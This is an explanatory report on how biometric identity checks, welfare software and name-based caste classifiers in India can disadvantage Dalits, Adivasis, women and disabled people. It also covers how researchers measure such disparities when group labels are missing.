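# Caste, gender and disability in India's automated systems: how software reproduces social hierarchies

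## Caste, gender and disability in India, and how hierarchy enters software

Indian governments and companies use software to check people's identity, decide who receives subsidised food and pensions, revise voter lists, search for suspects, track workers and judge applicants. Many of the people these systems handle belong to groups that ranked low in Indian society long before the software existed: oppressed castes, indigenous peoples, women and disabled people. Whether and how the software reproduces that ranking depends partly on its code and partly on the society that supplies its data.

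### Caste and its legal categories

Caste is a ranked order of groups that people enter by birth. In everyday life, the main unit is the *jati*, and India has thousands of them. Most jatis have a traditional occupation, such as priest, potter, leatherworker or sweeper, and their members customarily marry within the group. Hindu texts sort society into four broad classes, with Brahmins, the priests, at the top. People who handled carcasses, corpses or human waste, work the higher castes considered polluting, ranked below all four. The higher castes barred them from wells, temples and schools and avoided physical contact with them, a practice known as untouchability. The constitution of 1950 abolished untouchability and made practising it an offence, but the stigma and the old division of labour persisted. Most of the people who clean India's sewers still come from the castes once treated as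 untouchable.

Caste also extends well beyond Hinduism. Pew Research Center's *Measuring caste in India* describes a 2019–20 survey of nearly 30,000 adults in which 98% identified with a caste group and a third of Christians placed themselves in the lowest legal category.

Indian law uses lists of named groups. The Scheduled Castes (SC) list covers most of the castes once treated as "untouchable", many of whose members call themselves Dalits. The Scheduled Tribes (ST) list covers India's indigenous peoples, commonly called Adivasis. Other Backward Classes (OBC) is a much larger and looser category of castes that governments regard as socially and educationally disadvantaged. Everyone else falls into the "general" category. A system called reservation sets aside shares of university places and government jobs for SC, ST and OBC members. The denotified tribes are communities that colonial law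 listed as criminal by birth and that the government took off that list in 1952. They are now spread across the SC, ST and OBC lists, and some are on none of them.

### What the official figures cover

In the last completed census, in 2011, enumerators counted 201.4 million members of Scheduled Castes, 16.6% of the population, and 104.3 million members of Scheduled Tribes, 8.6%, according to the Census of India (2013). The official lists named 1,241 castes and 705 tribes. The shares varied widely by state. Scheduled Castes made up 31.9% of the population in Punjab and 0.1% in Mizoram, while Scheduled Tribes made up 94.4% in Mizoram and 0.6% in Uttar Pradesh.

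Even these shares depend on how they were measured. The census counted only Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists as SC, and enumerators checked each answer against the state's approved list. Pew's interviewers asked everyone and accepted their answers, and 25% said they were SC. The choice of baseline can reverse a finding. If Dalits made up 21% of the people a system refused, they would look over-represented compared with the census share but under-represented compared with Pew's.

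No official count of the OBC population exists. The commission whose report led to OBC job quotas in 1990 put the backward classes at about 52% of the population, an estimate ThePrint traces to the 1931 census. Among Pew's respondents, the OBC share was 35%. Deccan Herald reported that an official survey in 2019 found that 44.4% of rural households were OBC. The government asked about caste in a separate exercise in 2011 but withheld the results because of doubts about their quality.

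The census now under way is the first in independent India to ask everyone's caste, according to Down To Earth's *Census 2027 to include question related to caste* (2026). The pandemic delayed it from 2021. The door-to-door count began on 1 December 2026 in Goa, Punjab, Uttar Pradesh and most of Uttarakhand, and will cover most other states between 25 January and 28 February 2027, according to Prokerala's *Census 2027* (2026). IANS's *Centre notifies Census 2027 schedule; enumeration from Jan 25 to Feb 28* (2026) reported that Manipur has no date yet. Until the results appear, all caste shares in use are either fifteen years old or survey estimates.

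The new data may also be hard to use. Enumerators record each person's caste exactly as stated, without a list to choose from. Pronab Sen, a former chief statistician of India, told Ranjan (*Census 2027*, 2026) that the 2011 exercise also lacked a list and that officials could not sort the answers into meaningful groups. Sen would have preferred a single column with four options: SC, ST, OBC and others. The Pioneer's *Census 2027 to collect caste details for first time* (2026) reports that the questionnaire still has a separate question on SC or ST status. The SC and ST shares should therefore be easier to update than the OBC share, which depends on sorting millions of free-text replies.

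Official figures on gender are far more recent. The table gives percentages for people aged 15 and over from the Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation's *Results of Comprehensive Modular Survey* (2025). Interviewers visited about 35,000 households between January and March 2025.

| In the previous three months | Rural men | Rural women | Urban men | Urban women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
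| Used a mobile phone | 89.5 | 76.3 | 95.0 | 86.8 |
| Owned a mobile phone | 80.7 | 48.4 | 90.0 | 71.8 |
| Used the internet | 72.1 | 57.6 | 85.5 | 74.0 |

The gender gap in phone ownership is much wider than the gap in phone use. About 28% of rural women use a phone without owning one, compared with about 9% of rural men. This matters for any service that uses a phone number to identify a person.

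A second official source, the National Family Health Survey, shows that women's internet access has grown quickly, though more than a third had still never been online in 2023–24. NDTV reported that the share of women who had ever used the internet rose from 33.3% in 2019–21 to 64.3% in 2023–24, while the share with their own mobile phone rose more slowly, from 53.9% to 63.6%.

The telecom results have no equivalent table by caste. Interviewers recorded each household's social group (the official term for caste category), but they did so to check the consistency of the data, according to the National Statistics Office's *Note for data users*.

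Disability is the hardest of the three to count. The National Statistical Office's 2018 survey, *Persons with Disabilities in India*, put prevalence at 2.2%, with 2.4% among men and 1.9% among women. Only 28.8% of the disabled people it covered held a disability certificate, the document that normally proves a claim to disability benefits. The 2011 census also found 2.2%, or 26.8 million people, while the family health survey of 2019–21 found 1%. IDR, an online development journal, attributes the difference to narrower definitions in the health survey. The World Health Organization's worldwide estimate is 16%, and ThePrint's *No Indian Census has counted the disabled population right* uses this contrast to argue that Indian counts miss most disabled people. Part of the gap also comes from definitions, since the global figure includes much milder limitations. The government dropped the disability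 questions from the next health survey, and Outlook India's *India's Persons With Disabilities Left Out* (2026) reported that the survey's fact sheets contain no disability indicators.

### Aadhaar and the welfare programmes

Most of the systems that matter to poor households use Aadhaar, India's twelve-digit identity number, which more than a billion people have. At enrolment, an operator scans a person's fingerprints and irises, takes a photograph, and records their name, date of birth, gender and address. The issuing authority compares the new scans with those on file to stop anyone from enrolling twice.

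Later checks are simpler. The person gives their Aadhaar number and has a finger, eye or face scanned, and the central system compares the new scan with the stored one. It returns a yes if the similarity score passes a set level, called the match threshold. A one-time password sent to the registered mobile phone can replace the scan. Banks and phone companies use the same system to verify new customers, a process known as eKYC. Officials also add Aadhaar numbers to ration lists, pension files and bank records, which lets them link databases that were once separate. The Aadhaar Act of 2016 keeps caste, religion, income and medical history out of the identity record. This protects people against some kinds of profiling, but it also means the authority cannot break down failed checks by caste.

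Several programmes depend on these checks. The Public Distribution System sells or gives grain to households with a ration card, through local shops with a fingerprint device on the counter. A rural employment guarantee offers households a set number of days of paid manual work a year. A 2005 law known as MGNREGA created the guarantee, and a successor law replaced it in December 2025. A maternity scheme pays cash to pregnant women and new mothers, and village childcare centres called *anganwadis* give them food. The National Social Assistance Programme pays small pensions to poor people who are elderly, widowed or disabled. In October 2026 the cabinet renamed that programme, extended it to 2030–31 at a cost of about ₹534 billion and widened eligibility for disability pensions, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt clears ₹53k-cr for social aid scheme; revises disability pension norms* (2026).

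### How a social hierarchy becomes an automated one

These systems can all treat groups differently without a rule that mentions caste, gender or disability, and this can happen in at least seven ways. Several of the examples below come from interviews by Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, the paper that did most to frame this debate.

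- Biased records carry the prejudices of whoever made them. Interviewees worried that safety apps, which score neighbourhoods from the reports of mainly middle-class users, marked Dalit, Muslim and slum areas as dangerous.
- Missing records leave people out of the picture altogether. India's covid-19 contact-tracing app could not register the contacts of people who had no smartphone.
- A proxy is a recorded feature that carries information about an unrecorded one, as a surname often does about caste. Some lending apps counted car-racing games on a phone as a sign of good credit, which favours young men.
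- Rules may assume a standard family or a standard body. A model built around family units can treat a shared home of Hijras, a transgender and intersex community, as fraudulent or fail to see it.
- Thresholds set to catch fraud also catch honest people. A fingerprint threshold strict enough to stop impostors will refuse more labourers whose work has worn down their ridges.
- Access to devices is unequal. A one-time password for a woman's benefit may arrive on her husband's phone.
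- The burden of correcting an error falls on the person who suffers it. A labourer whose pension stops because of a misspelt name may lose several days' wages travelling between offices to prove who she is.

A developer can reduce the harm from biased records or proxies by changing the data or the model, but these changes do not help a woman without a phone or a pensioner who cannot find the official responsible for the mistake. This point is close to the centre of Sambasivan and her co-authors' argument.

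### The case against imported fairness methods

The authors, all then at Google Research, interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who had worked with marginalised communities or on social justice for ten to thirty years. Eleven were computer scientists and nine were activists; the rest came mainly from law, policy and the social sciences. The authors also studied policy documents, news reports and deployments from the launch of Aadhaar in 2009 onwards.

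Sambasivan and colleagues argue that fairness tests developed around American problems rest on conditions that India often lacks. These tests check whether a model treats racial groups or men and women differently, using measures such as "equal opportunity", which requires that among people who merit a good outcome, the same share in each group receives it. American researchers can draw on large public datasets of names, for instance, but no comparable Indian dataset was readily available. Skin tone is a weaker indicator of caste than it is of race in the United States. Postcodes are also weaker evidence in India, because slums and expensive houses often share one.

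A more basic assumption is that each record describes one person. It fails when women borrow phones, migrants change numbers, or male heads of household answer surveys for women whose names go on the form. One interviewee had studied women who took out and repaid loans in male relatives' names because they expected credit scoring to count against them. A lender's model trained on those records would associate repayment with men, even though women had repaid the loans.

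Interviewees described developers, mostly men from privileged castes and classes, who treated Indian users as test subjects and gave them few ways to complain. They also described governments that adopted automated tools early and with great confidence, while few journalists or researchers had the access to check these tools. Automation had removed some of the local officials people used to turn to. One interviewee said that when a central server makes the decision, communities "don't even know what has gone wrong".

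"Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond" concludes that adapting a model to India is not enough alone and can be window dressing. One example is a face recognition service used by police in eight states. Its makers retrained a Western model on photographs of Indian film stars, who are overwhelmingly fair-skinned and able-bodied.

The proposed remedies have three parts. Developers should rebuild data and tests around Indian categories, including caste, religion and disability. They should also learn from India's reservation system, which already allocates places by quota but which most fairness research had ignored. Affected communities should help define the problems and design the systems, with cheap devices, text-free interfaces and human intermediaries where people need them. Finally, the country needs journalists, civil society groups, courts and researchers who can inspect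 systems and force changes, which requires openness about datasets, models and known failures.

The paper's claim that American methods do not transfer to India is strongest for the inputs those methods need. A comparison of error rates works the same way for Dalits as for Black Americans once someone has the group labels, and the paper recommends several standard tests, such as altering one detail of an input to see whether the output changes. The main things India lacks are the labels, the access and anyone obliged to act on the result. The interviews record what experienced people had seen or feared, but they do not measure how often any system fails or for whom. The paper's description of half the population as having no internet access is also out of date, as the 2025 survey shows.

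### Harm to the poor and disparity between groups

The paper's table of harms by caste lists low phone ownership and low literacy next to gaps in face recognition accuracy. These are different kinds of problem, but discussions of Indian systems often don't distinguish between a system that fails poor people and one that fails a particular caste, gender or disability group more than other groups of similar income.

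The effects of caste and poverty are easy to confuse because the two overlap heavily. In 2011–12, rural Scheduled Tribe households spent on average 65% as much per person as general-category households, and Scheduled Caste households spent 73% as much, according to The Hindu. Any burden on the poor will therefore fall more often on Dalits and Adivasis.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that a fingerprint check refuses 10% of poor households and 2% of better-off ones, whatever their caste. Suppose also that 60% of Dalit households are poor, compared with 30% of other households. The check would then refuse 6.8% of Dalit households and 4.4% of others. The disparity ratio, which is the rate of harm in one group divided by the rate in another, would be about 1.5, even though a poor Dalit household faces the same risk as a poor household of another caste.

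That ratio still reflects a real harm. Dalits are poorer in large part because of caste, so a researcher who holds income constant leaves out one of the main ways caste harms them. But the remedy depends on whether poverty alone explains the disparity. If the machine rejects all poor people at the same rate, a better scanner or a manual alternative at the shop would remove most of the disparity. If it rejects Dalits more often than their equally poor neighbours, there is another cause, perhaps the shopkeeper's discretion, the condition of hands after particular kinds of labour, or a clerk's spelling of a name.

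Many of the documented cases in India establish only the first claim. A typical field report counts the people in a poor district who lost rations or wages. This shows that poor people were harmed, but without a comparison group of similar income, it cannot show that caste made any further difference.

Gender and disability are sometimes easier than caste to separate from poverty. Husbands and wives share a household, so household income cannot account for most of the 32-point gap in phone ownership between rural men and women. A face check that requires blinking excludes people who cannot blink, whatever their income. Caste is usually harder to separate because families of different castes live in different houses, often in different parts of the village, and have different incomes. To isolate the effect of caste, a researcher has to compare Dalit and other households of similar means that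 faced the same system, which requires knowing each household's caste.

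## How disparities are measured when caste and disability are not recorded

To compare how a system treats two groups, a researcher needs to know how many people from each group went through it and how many of them it harmed. An agency usually has a list of the people whose pension or ration card it stopped, but the list rarely records their caste or whether they are disabled. Researchers must therefore find out each person's group, estimate it, or run a test in which they assign the group themselves.

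The usual summary figure is the disparity ratio, which is one group's rate divided by another's. If 10% of Dalit pensioners and 5% of other pensioners lose their payments, the ratio is 2.0. Equal rates give 1.0. The ratio depends heavily on which outcome the researcher counts. In the same example, 90% of Dalit pensioners and 95% of the others keep their payments, which gives a ratio of 0.95 and looks close to equal treatment. Both rates need to be reported with the ratio because it hides scale, and rates of 0.2% and 0.1% would also give 2.0.

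### Linking outcomes to a survey

The most direct method starts from a survey that asked people their caste and whether they had a disability. The researcher looks for the same people in the agency's files and compares what happened to each group. Matching people is easy if both sources hold the same identity number. Otherwise the researcher has to use names, relatives' names and places, which is harder because Indian names have many spellings.

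IDinsight, a research organisation, tried to match people to voter rolls. Its staff listed 7,769 adults in 13 places in northern India, but 43.2% of them did not give a voter number, so it wrote a program to match people by name. The program began with exact matches on a person's name and a relative's name, removed those people, and then loosened the criteria step by step. The order matters because an early false match removes a record that belongs to someone else. The program also allowed for letters that Hindi typists often swap, such as "b" and "v", and ignored the word "Devi", which the rolls add to only some women's names.

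IDinsight could check the results for 2,530 people whose voter numbers showed the correct match. The program matched 93.1% of them correctly and 2.3% wrongly, and left 4.6% unmatched. A standard statistical command found only 47.5% of the matches.

Those 2,530 people could all produce a voter number, so their papers may have been in better order than most. A more serious problem is that the error that harms someone may also keep her out of the study. If a misspelt name stops a widow's pension, for example, it may also stop the researcher from finding her in the pension file. Link rates for each caste and sex would show whether this is likely.

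A register of people with disability certificates is a poor substitute for a survey. Most disabled people have no certificate, so comparing certificate holders with everyone else would count most disabled people as non-disabled.

### Inferring a group from a name

Where no survey covers the right people, researchers often estimate the group from names. The standard American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines two facts about a person. The first is the racial make-up of everyone with that surname, from a census table. The second is where the person lives. In symbols,

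P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(place | group).

The formula assumes that surname and place are unrelated within a group. *ℓBISG* (2026) notes that few countries have the surname table the formula needs, and proposes a version that uses lists of names associated with each group instead.

Researchers in India have mostly trained software on the names of people whose group they already knew. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2023), in *It's All in the Name*, did this for religion, using a 2006 survey of about 115,000 rural households. Their simpler models break a name into short runs of letters and learn how strongly each run points to one group. A more complex neural network reads the letters in sequence. It learned that "F", "Q", "Z" and the ending "-uddin" suggest a Muslim name, while "P", "V" and "dev" suggest a non-Muslim one. Because the models work on parts of names, they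 can classify names that were not in their training data. An older program that looked up whole names could classify only 65% of the same test set.

The preferred model had an F1 score of 95.6 out of 100 on the survey and 91.5 on 20,000 household heads in rural Uttar Pradesh, most of whom had only a first name on file. F1 combines the share of people labelled Muslim who are Muslim with the share of Muslims the model labels correctly. Adding a parent's or spouse's name raised the score to 97.3 on the survey and 96.6 in Uttar Pradesh. With a first name alone, the score was about 85. Single-name results were also worse for women, who made up a tenth of the training data.

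Caste is much harder to infer from names than religion. Muslim names come mainly from Arabic, Persian and Turkish and most other Indian names from Sanskrit or Dravidian languages, but Dalit and Brahmin Hindus draw on the same languages. In *Decoding Demographic un-fairness from Indian Names*, Vahini, Bantupalli and colleagues (2022) predicted gender with up to 97% accuracy. For caste, they only tried to separate the general category from Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes combined, and their accuracy was about 73% using the full name and 75% when they added the person's state.

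One reason is that the same surname can indicate different castes in different regions. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to sort names from Bihar land records and names of elected village heads in Rajasthan into the four legal categories. The table shows the percentage of names the model classified correctly.

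| Category | Bihar | Rajasthan |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled Castes | 97.3 | 48.0 |
| Scheduled Tribes | 58.7 | 72.0 |
| Other Backward Classes | 60.0 | 57.3 |
| General | 80.0 | 50.7 |
| All | 74.0 | 57.0 |

Bihar has well-known Dalit surnames such as Paswan, while the Rajasthan names had no consistent caste markers. Each category had only 75 names, so the Rajasthan accuracy figure for Scheduled Caste (SC) names could be off by about 11 percentage points either way. Even so, a model's accuracy in one state does not show how accurate it will be in another. The same model correctly separated SC from Scheduled Tribe (ST) members of parliament in 129 of 130 cases, but its training data may have included text about those politicians.

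Many surnames also belong to several castes. *Political Power-Sharing, Firm Entry, and Economic Growth* (2026), which uses language models to link politicians with company directors from the same community, treats each surname as belonging to several related jatis. Other names reveal almost nothing, in some cases because people chose them to hide their caste, as many Indians did after independence by adopting surnames such as Kumar. In Bihar, people may use a neutral name at school and work and a traditional one in private life or to claim certain state benefits. Women's names are even harder to match to a caste, because a wife may take her husband's surname or officials may record her simply as "Devi", which women of many castes use.

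Bhupatiraju, Chen and colleagues, in *Caste Aside?*, faced all these problems when studying more than a million judgments of the Patna High Court, in Bihar. They inferred caste from surnames, using 90% of 22.4 million household records from the 2011 caste exercise to learn which surnames went with which category and the other 10% to test the result. They report 92% accuracy on the training records and 87% on the test records. These figures are less impressive than they look because SC and ST members together made up only about 17% of Bihar's population in 2011, so a program that labelled everyone "other" would have been right about 83% of the time.

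The method assigns caste labels partly by chance. About 12% of people called Kumar in the training data were SC, so the program gives each Kumar in the court records a 12% chance of an SC label. The total number of SC labels is reasonable if litigants resemble the general population, as the study assumes. But the method cannot show whether the court treats Dalit Kumars differently from other Kumars, because the labels don't identify which Kumars are Dalit. About half of the petitioners had neutral names. The study found slightly worse outcomes for these petitioners before some judges, which is evidence about names more than about caste.

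Ash, Asher and colleagues (2023) studied 5 million criminal cases from across India in *In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary*. They inferred gender and religion with over 97% accuracy but judged that assigning caste categories from names was "not feasible". For caste, they recorded only whether the judge and defendant shared a surname. Judges did not favour defendants with the same surname overall, but they did when the name was rare.

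### What labelling errors do to the ratio

An invented example shows how a fairly good classifier distorts a result. Of 10,000 people, 2,000 belong to group D, and 10% of them lose benefits. Among the other 8,000, 5% lose benefits, so the true ratio of the two rates is 2.0. A name classifier labels 80% of D's members as D, but also 10% of the others. In the sums below, the first number refers to true members of D.

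| Classifier's label | People | Lost benefits | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1,600 + 800 = 2,400 | 160 + 40 = 200 | 8.3% |
| Other | 400 + 7,200 = 7,600 | 40 + 360 = 400 | 5.3% |

The measured ratio is about 1.6 because mixing the groups makes their rates more similar. If the classifier recognised only 48% of D, as Gemini did with SC names from Rajasthan, the ratio would fall to about 1.4. A researcher who knows the error rates can use them to calculate the true figures, but those error rates have to be measured on people similar to those being studied.

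All of this assumes that, within each group, people with the wrong label lose benefits as often as people with the right one. Suppose that clerks misspell some D names, and that a misspelling both stops the benefit and makes the classifier more likely to mislabel the person. The classifier still labels 80% of D correctly overall, but only half of those who lost benefits. The measured disparity then disappears, with rates of 5.8% for D and 6.1% for the others.

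Related errors can also exaggerate a gap. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an invented example in which a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The favoured group makes up 70% of the rich area and 30% of the poor one, so its approval rate is 70%, against 30% for the other group. An auditor who labels everyone by the majority group in their neighbourhood would measure 100% against 0%, a gap of 100 points instead of the true 40.

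American regulators used BISG in a case that led to a $98 million fine against a car-loan company, and later studies found that the method tended to overstate disparities. Its errors also vary with wealth. Dasanaike found that it mislabelled about 40% of Black voters in the poorest parts of North Carolina and over 65% in the richest. Something similar could happen in Bihar. In the Patna study, 19% of senior government employees were called Kumar, a caste-neutral name, compared with 7% of farmers. If successful Dalits more often have neutral names, a classifier will mostly identify the poorer ones.

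A common fix is to weight each person by their probability of belonging to a group instead of giving them a single label, so that someone named Kumar counts as 0.12 of an SC person. In the neighbourhood example, this recovers the true gap exactly. The method works only if group membership makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same name and address. But that difference is often the discrimination an audit is meant to detect, and *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) shows that it biases the weighted estimate.

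*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) offers a way around this. Its method allows group membership to affect the outcome, but assumes that the surname does not once group, place and other recorded details are known. That is a poor assumption when an employer reacts to surnames, or when software rejects a pensioner because two offices spelt her surname differently.

### Comparing districts and constituencies

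Published data often give the SC share of a district and the number of people who lost benefits there, but comparing the two can mislead. Suppose 40% of people in one district are SC and 8% of residents lose their rations, while in another the figures are 10% and 5%. A straight line through these points gives an estimated loss rate of 14% for SC members and 4% for everyone else.

But the first district might have worse mobile coverage, so that its fingerprint devices fail for 8% of people of every caste. Inferring individual rates from area averages is known as the ecological fallacy. Area averages can also hide a disparity, since a district with an average exclusion rate may contain a Dalit hamlet where the rate is several times higher.

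Parliamentary constituencies need particular care because residents of all castes vote in seats reserved for Scheduled Castes, although only Scheduled Caste candidates can stand there. A seat's reserved status therefore shows its member's category but very little about any one voter's. Comparisons between places are more useful for deciding where to investigate than for measuring a disparity. Using smaller areas helps, as does comparing the same places before and after a change, but neither method identifies which residents lost out.

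### Tests that change one detail

In a counterfactual test, the researcher invents the applicants and so knows which group each belongs to. Two applications are identical except for a surname, so any consistent difference in the replies must come from the name. Most Indian evidence of this kind concerns human recruiters.

In the best-known study, by Sukhadeo Thorat and Paul Attewell, researchers sent 4,808 job applications (Johnson 2007, *Discrimination rife in Indian economy*). The odds of a positive reply for an applicant with a Dalit surname were about two-thirds of those for one with a high-caste surname. *Urban Labour Market Discrimination* (Thorat, Attewell and Rizvi 2009) concludes that discrimination begins at the first stage of an application.

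Other tests showed a more uneven pattern. For *Labor market discrimination in Delhi* (2009), Banerjee, Bertrand and colleagues sent 3,160 invented résumés to 371 job openings. They found no caste gap for software jobs but a large one for call centres, mainly affecting OBC applicants. In *Evidence on Caste Based Discrimination*, low-caste applicants had to send 20% more résumés to get the same response, and the gap was larger when the recruiter was male or Hindu.

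Researchers also use this test on software, including language models. They can run thousands of pairs, which lets them detect small differences. Names don't indicate disability, so the application has to mention it, for instance by referring to a wheelchair.

Because these experiments need recognisable surnames, they provide little evidence about how systems treat Dalits with neutral names. A system may also pass the test and still rank Dalits lower, because changing the surname leaves other caste information in the job application. The India Forum's *Algorithms Don't Need Your Surname to Guess Your Caste. That's a Problem* (2026) lists address, college, father's occupation and gaps in employment among these details. To detect their effect, an auditor needs realistic applications from each group, with the differences in schooling and address that usually go with caste.

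Auditors can apply the same method to databases by fabricating records. To test software that links welfare files, an auditor might invent one woman with two records, one of which adds "Devi" to her name, and two different men who are both called Ram Kumar. Because the auditor knows which records belong to the same person, they can count how often the software splits one person into two or merges two people into one for each style of name. But the auditor chooses the mistakes, so the test shows how the software handles a particular misspelling, while only real files show how often clerks make it. The test also requires access to the software, which Amnesty International had difficulty getting when it tried to audit a welfare system in Telangana.

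### Randomised rollouts

When a government introduces a new system in stages, it can draw lots to decide which areas get it first. With enough areas, the early and late groups will be similar in caste, income and phone coverage, so a difference between them afterwards is probably due to the system. Researchers can measure the average effect without knowing anyone's caste. To learn whether Dalits fared worse, they must survey households in both groups of areas and ask their caste. Detecting a difference in effect between Dalits and others takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size, even if half the sample is Dalit.

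One large Indian study of this kind is disputed. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) examined biometric checks in the food programme and concluded that corruption fell but that 1.5–2 million legitimate recipients lost access at some point. The study combined a randomised experiment with a natural experiment, in which nobody assigned the change by lot. The economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors objected in *Balancing corruption and exclusion* (Ideas for India) that summaries of the work implied there was experimental evidence that the fingerprint checks had reduced theft, when there was none. The finding from the natural experiment may still be right, but researchers have to rule out the effects of everything else that changed at the same time.

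Choosing by lot which areas receive a system first also measures only the effect of introducing it. The comparison ends once the remaining areas receive the system, so it cannot test later changes to the software.

### Field surveys, complaints and official records

A field survey is often the only way to reach people who no longer appear in a database. Researchers draw a random sample of households, ask about caste, disability and benefits, and check the answers against official lists. A sample drawn from current pensioners will miss everyone whose pension has stopped, and daytime visits may miss migrants and labourers. Surveying villages because activists have reported trouble there can show what goes wrong, but not how common those problems are across the state.

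Complaints are easier to collect and more misleading. In the example above, 200 members of group D and 400 others out of 10,000 people lost benefits. If 10% of those D members complain and 20% of the others do, the office receives 20 complaints from D and 80 from everyone else. Group D makes up a fifth of both the complaints and the population, so the office sees no disparity, even though D members lost benefits at twice the rate of others. People who cannot afford a day's travel, or who fear the official, are the least likely to complain. Court records have the same flaw, and Bhupatiraju and colleagues warn that their results may reflect which cases reach the High Court as well as what happens there.

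RTI requests can supply information that surveys and complaints do not. The Reuters Institute's *How journalists can hold algorithms accountable in India* advises reporters to ask for contracts, user manuals, impact assessments and evaluation reports, and to find out the error rates and how people can appeal. It also recommends following individual decisions through the case files of lawyers and community groups. Chakradhar Buddha of LibTech India, a research group, used an RTI request to ask whether the government had run a pilot before launching its attendance app for rural workers, and the first answer was no. Such a reply is strong evidence about how officials introduced a system, but it cannot provide a disparity ratio unless the office recorded caste.

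Whatever the data source, samples quickly become too small when caste, gender and disability are combined. In a random sample of 10,000 people, about 1,660 would be SC, about 830 of those would be women, and around 16 of the women would be disabled at the official rate. If two of the 16 had lost a benefit, the measured rate would be 12.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 38%. A study can recruit more disabled Dalit women, then weight the results to match the population. Without that step, a finding of "no significant difference" for them is very weak evidence that no disparity exists.

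### The dispute over collecting caste data

Most of these difficulties would shrink if agencies recorded caste and disability. The argument for recording caste is that it can affect decisions even when it is left out of the file. The India Forum essay argues that when surnames are hidden in recruitment, software can still infer caste from other information, while the employer can call the result neutral. An auditor without caste data cannot disprove that claim. As a compromise, American law lets lenders ask applicants to state their race voluntarily, provided the answer is used only to check compliance.

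The case against recording such data is that a record made for an audit can be used for other purposes. The 2011 caste exercise shows the risk. The government never officially released the data, but researchers copied household records with SC and ST status from the public website of the rural employment programme. Those records are now the basis of the Patna study and of appeler's *Outkast*, a free software package that gives the caste make-up of a surname by state and year of birth.

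Outkast's developers have changed their position on its use. Their earlier *Outkast Documentation* offered a tool for "inferring caste from Indian names", and an older description by appeler said its purpose was to help people "assess, highlight, and fight unfairness". The August 2026 version tells users not to label individuals or fill in missing caste data, which rules out much of the auditing described above. It also withholds any combination of surname, state and birth year with fewer than 100 records. This keeps 83% of the records but only 7.5% of the combinations, so people with rare surnames are largely excluded. The developers note that they cannot recall older releases.

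Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi are less worried about their religion classifier. They argue that employers, landlords and rioters can already infer religion from a name and that the government has its own records, so the classifier will mainly benefit researchers who expose discrimination. This argument is persuasive for a landlord with one applicant but weaker for anyone with a list of millions, because the models classify at least 50,000 names a second. Researchers have already used one to label more than 25 million households in Uttar Pradesh. That speed makes it possible to target a whole state's voters or tenants, and also to check whether someone else has done so, as the Sabar Institute does with surname counts from voter lists.

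To compare large groups, such as SC members with others or women with men, an audit would need only a few thousand claimants to volunteer their caste and disability to a body separate from the welfare office. Small communities are harder to measure, because a sample of that size might include only a handful of people from a particular denotified tribe. Measuring how a policing system treats them would take something close to a full list of their names, and colonial police once used such lists against them.

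## Fingerprint and face checks for food and maternity benefits

The Public Distribution System supplies grain to about 800 million people, and a household normally has to pass a fingerprint check to collect its share. Researchers have studied these checks with a randomised rollout and a household survey, so the evidence on them is better than for most systems that use Aadhaar.

### A ration-shop transaction

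According to the People's Archive of Rural India, the shopkeeper types the number of the family's ration card into a small machine, which lists the people on the card. The customer finds her name and puts a finger on the scanner. The machine sends the scan and her Aadhaar number to the central system, which checks whether they match. If they do, the shopkeeper hands over grain for each person on the list.

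Errors in the ration records can also shut people out, and better scanners would not fix them. Pathan Mahammad Ali Khan, a vegetable vendor in Andhra Pradesh, linked his Aadhaar number to his family's card in 2016, soon after the state made linking compulsory. Within weeks the machine was showing four family members instead of five, and his photograph had appeared on a card in a city more than 250 kilometres away. His fingerprints were fine, but the machine had no name to check them against. In Jharkhand, a farmer named Gangadhar found his Aadhaar number attached to his wife's ration record. The shopkeeper turned him away because her name seemed to appear twice, IDR reported.

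Fingerprint scans often fail for construction workers, domestic workers and farmers because the ridges on their fingers are worn. Older people's prints fade, and young children's have not fully formed. People with no usable fingers or eyes may be unable to attempt the check at all. Dalits and Adivasis do a large share of India's heavy manual work, so their scans probably fail more often than other people's, though no one can confirm this from Aadhaar's own records.

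The machine also needs a network connection. The government of Odisha, a state with many remote Adivasi villages, had to extend a verification deadline because cardholders could not update their details at 341 shops. Local failures matter more than central ones. The Aadhaar authority acknowledged 54 hours of disruption in 2023, about 0.6% of the year, whereas a village without a signal has the problem every month. In the city of Hyderabad, 66% of households also reported a fault in at least one of the system's five technical components, according to a 2017 study cited by IDR.

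A customer whose check fails can try another finger or send a relative, and some shopkeepers hand over the grain anyway. The *State of Aadhaar* report of 2020, also cited by IDR, found that more than 30% of people whose check failed at a ration shop got nothing. The others got at least some grain, often perhaps because the shopkeeper chose to help, and shopkeepers may not help every caste equally.

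### The match threshold

This check is called one-to-one verification because the system compares the scan only with the record stored under the customer's number, while police face searches compare one image with a whole database.

Two scans of the same finger are never identical, because the skin stretches and the finger lands at a different angle each time. Software therefore compares scans by similarity. It reduces each scan to a template, which for a fingerprint is mainly a map of the points where ridges end or fork, and accepts a match if the two templates' similarity score is above a threshold. A false rejection occurs when the right person scores too low, and a false acceptance occurs when an impostor scores high enough. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

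The invented figures below show how this affects two groups of genuine customers.

| Threshold | Office workers refused | Labourers refused | Impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.2% | 3% | 1% |
| 50 | 1% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 60 | 4% | 20% | 0.01% |

Raising the threshold from 40 to 60 lowers the ratio of labourers' rejection rate to office workers' from 15 to 5, but widens the gap between the two rates from 2.8 to 16 percentage points. The stricter setting turns away one labourer in five, yet an official who looked only at the ratio would think it was fairer.

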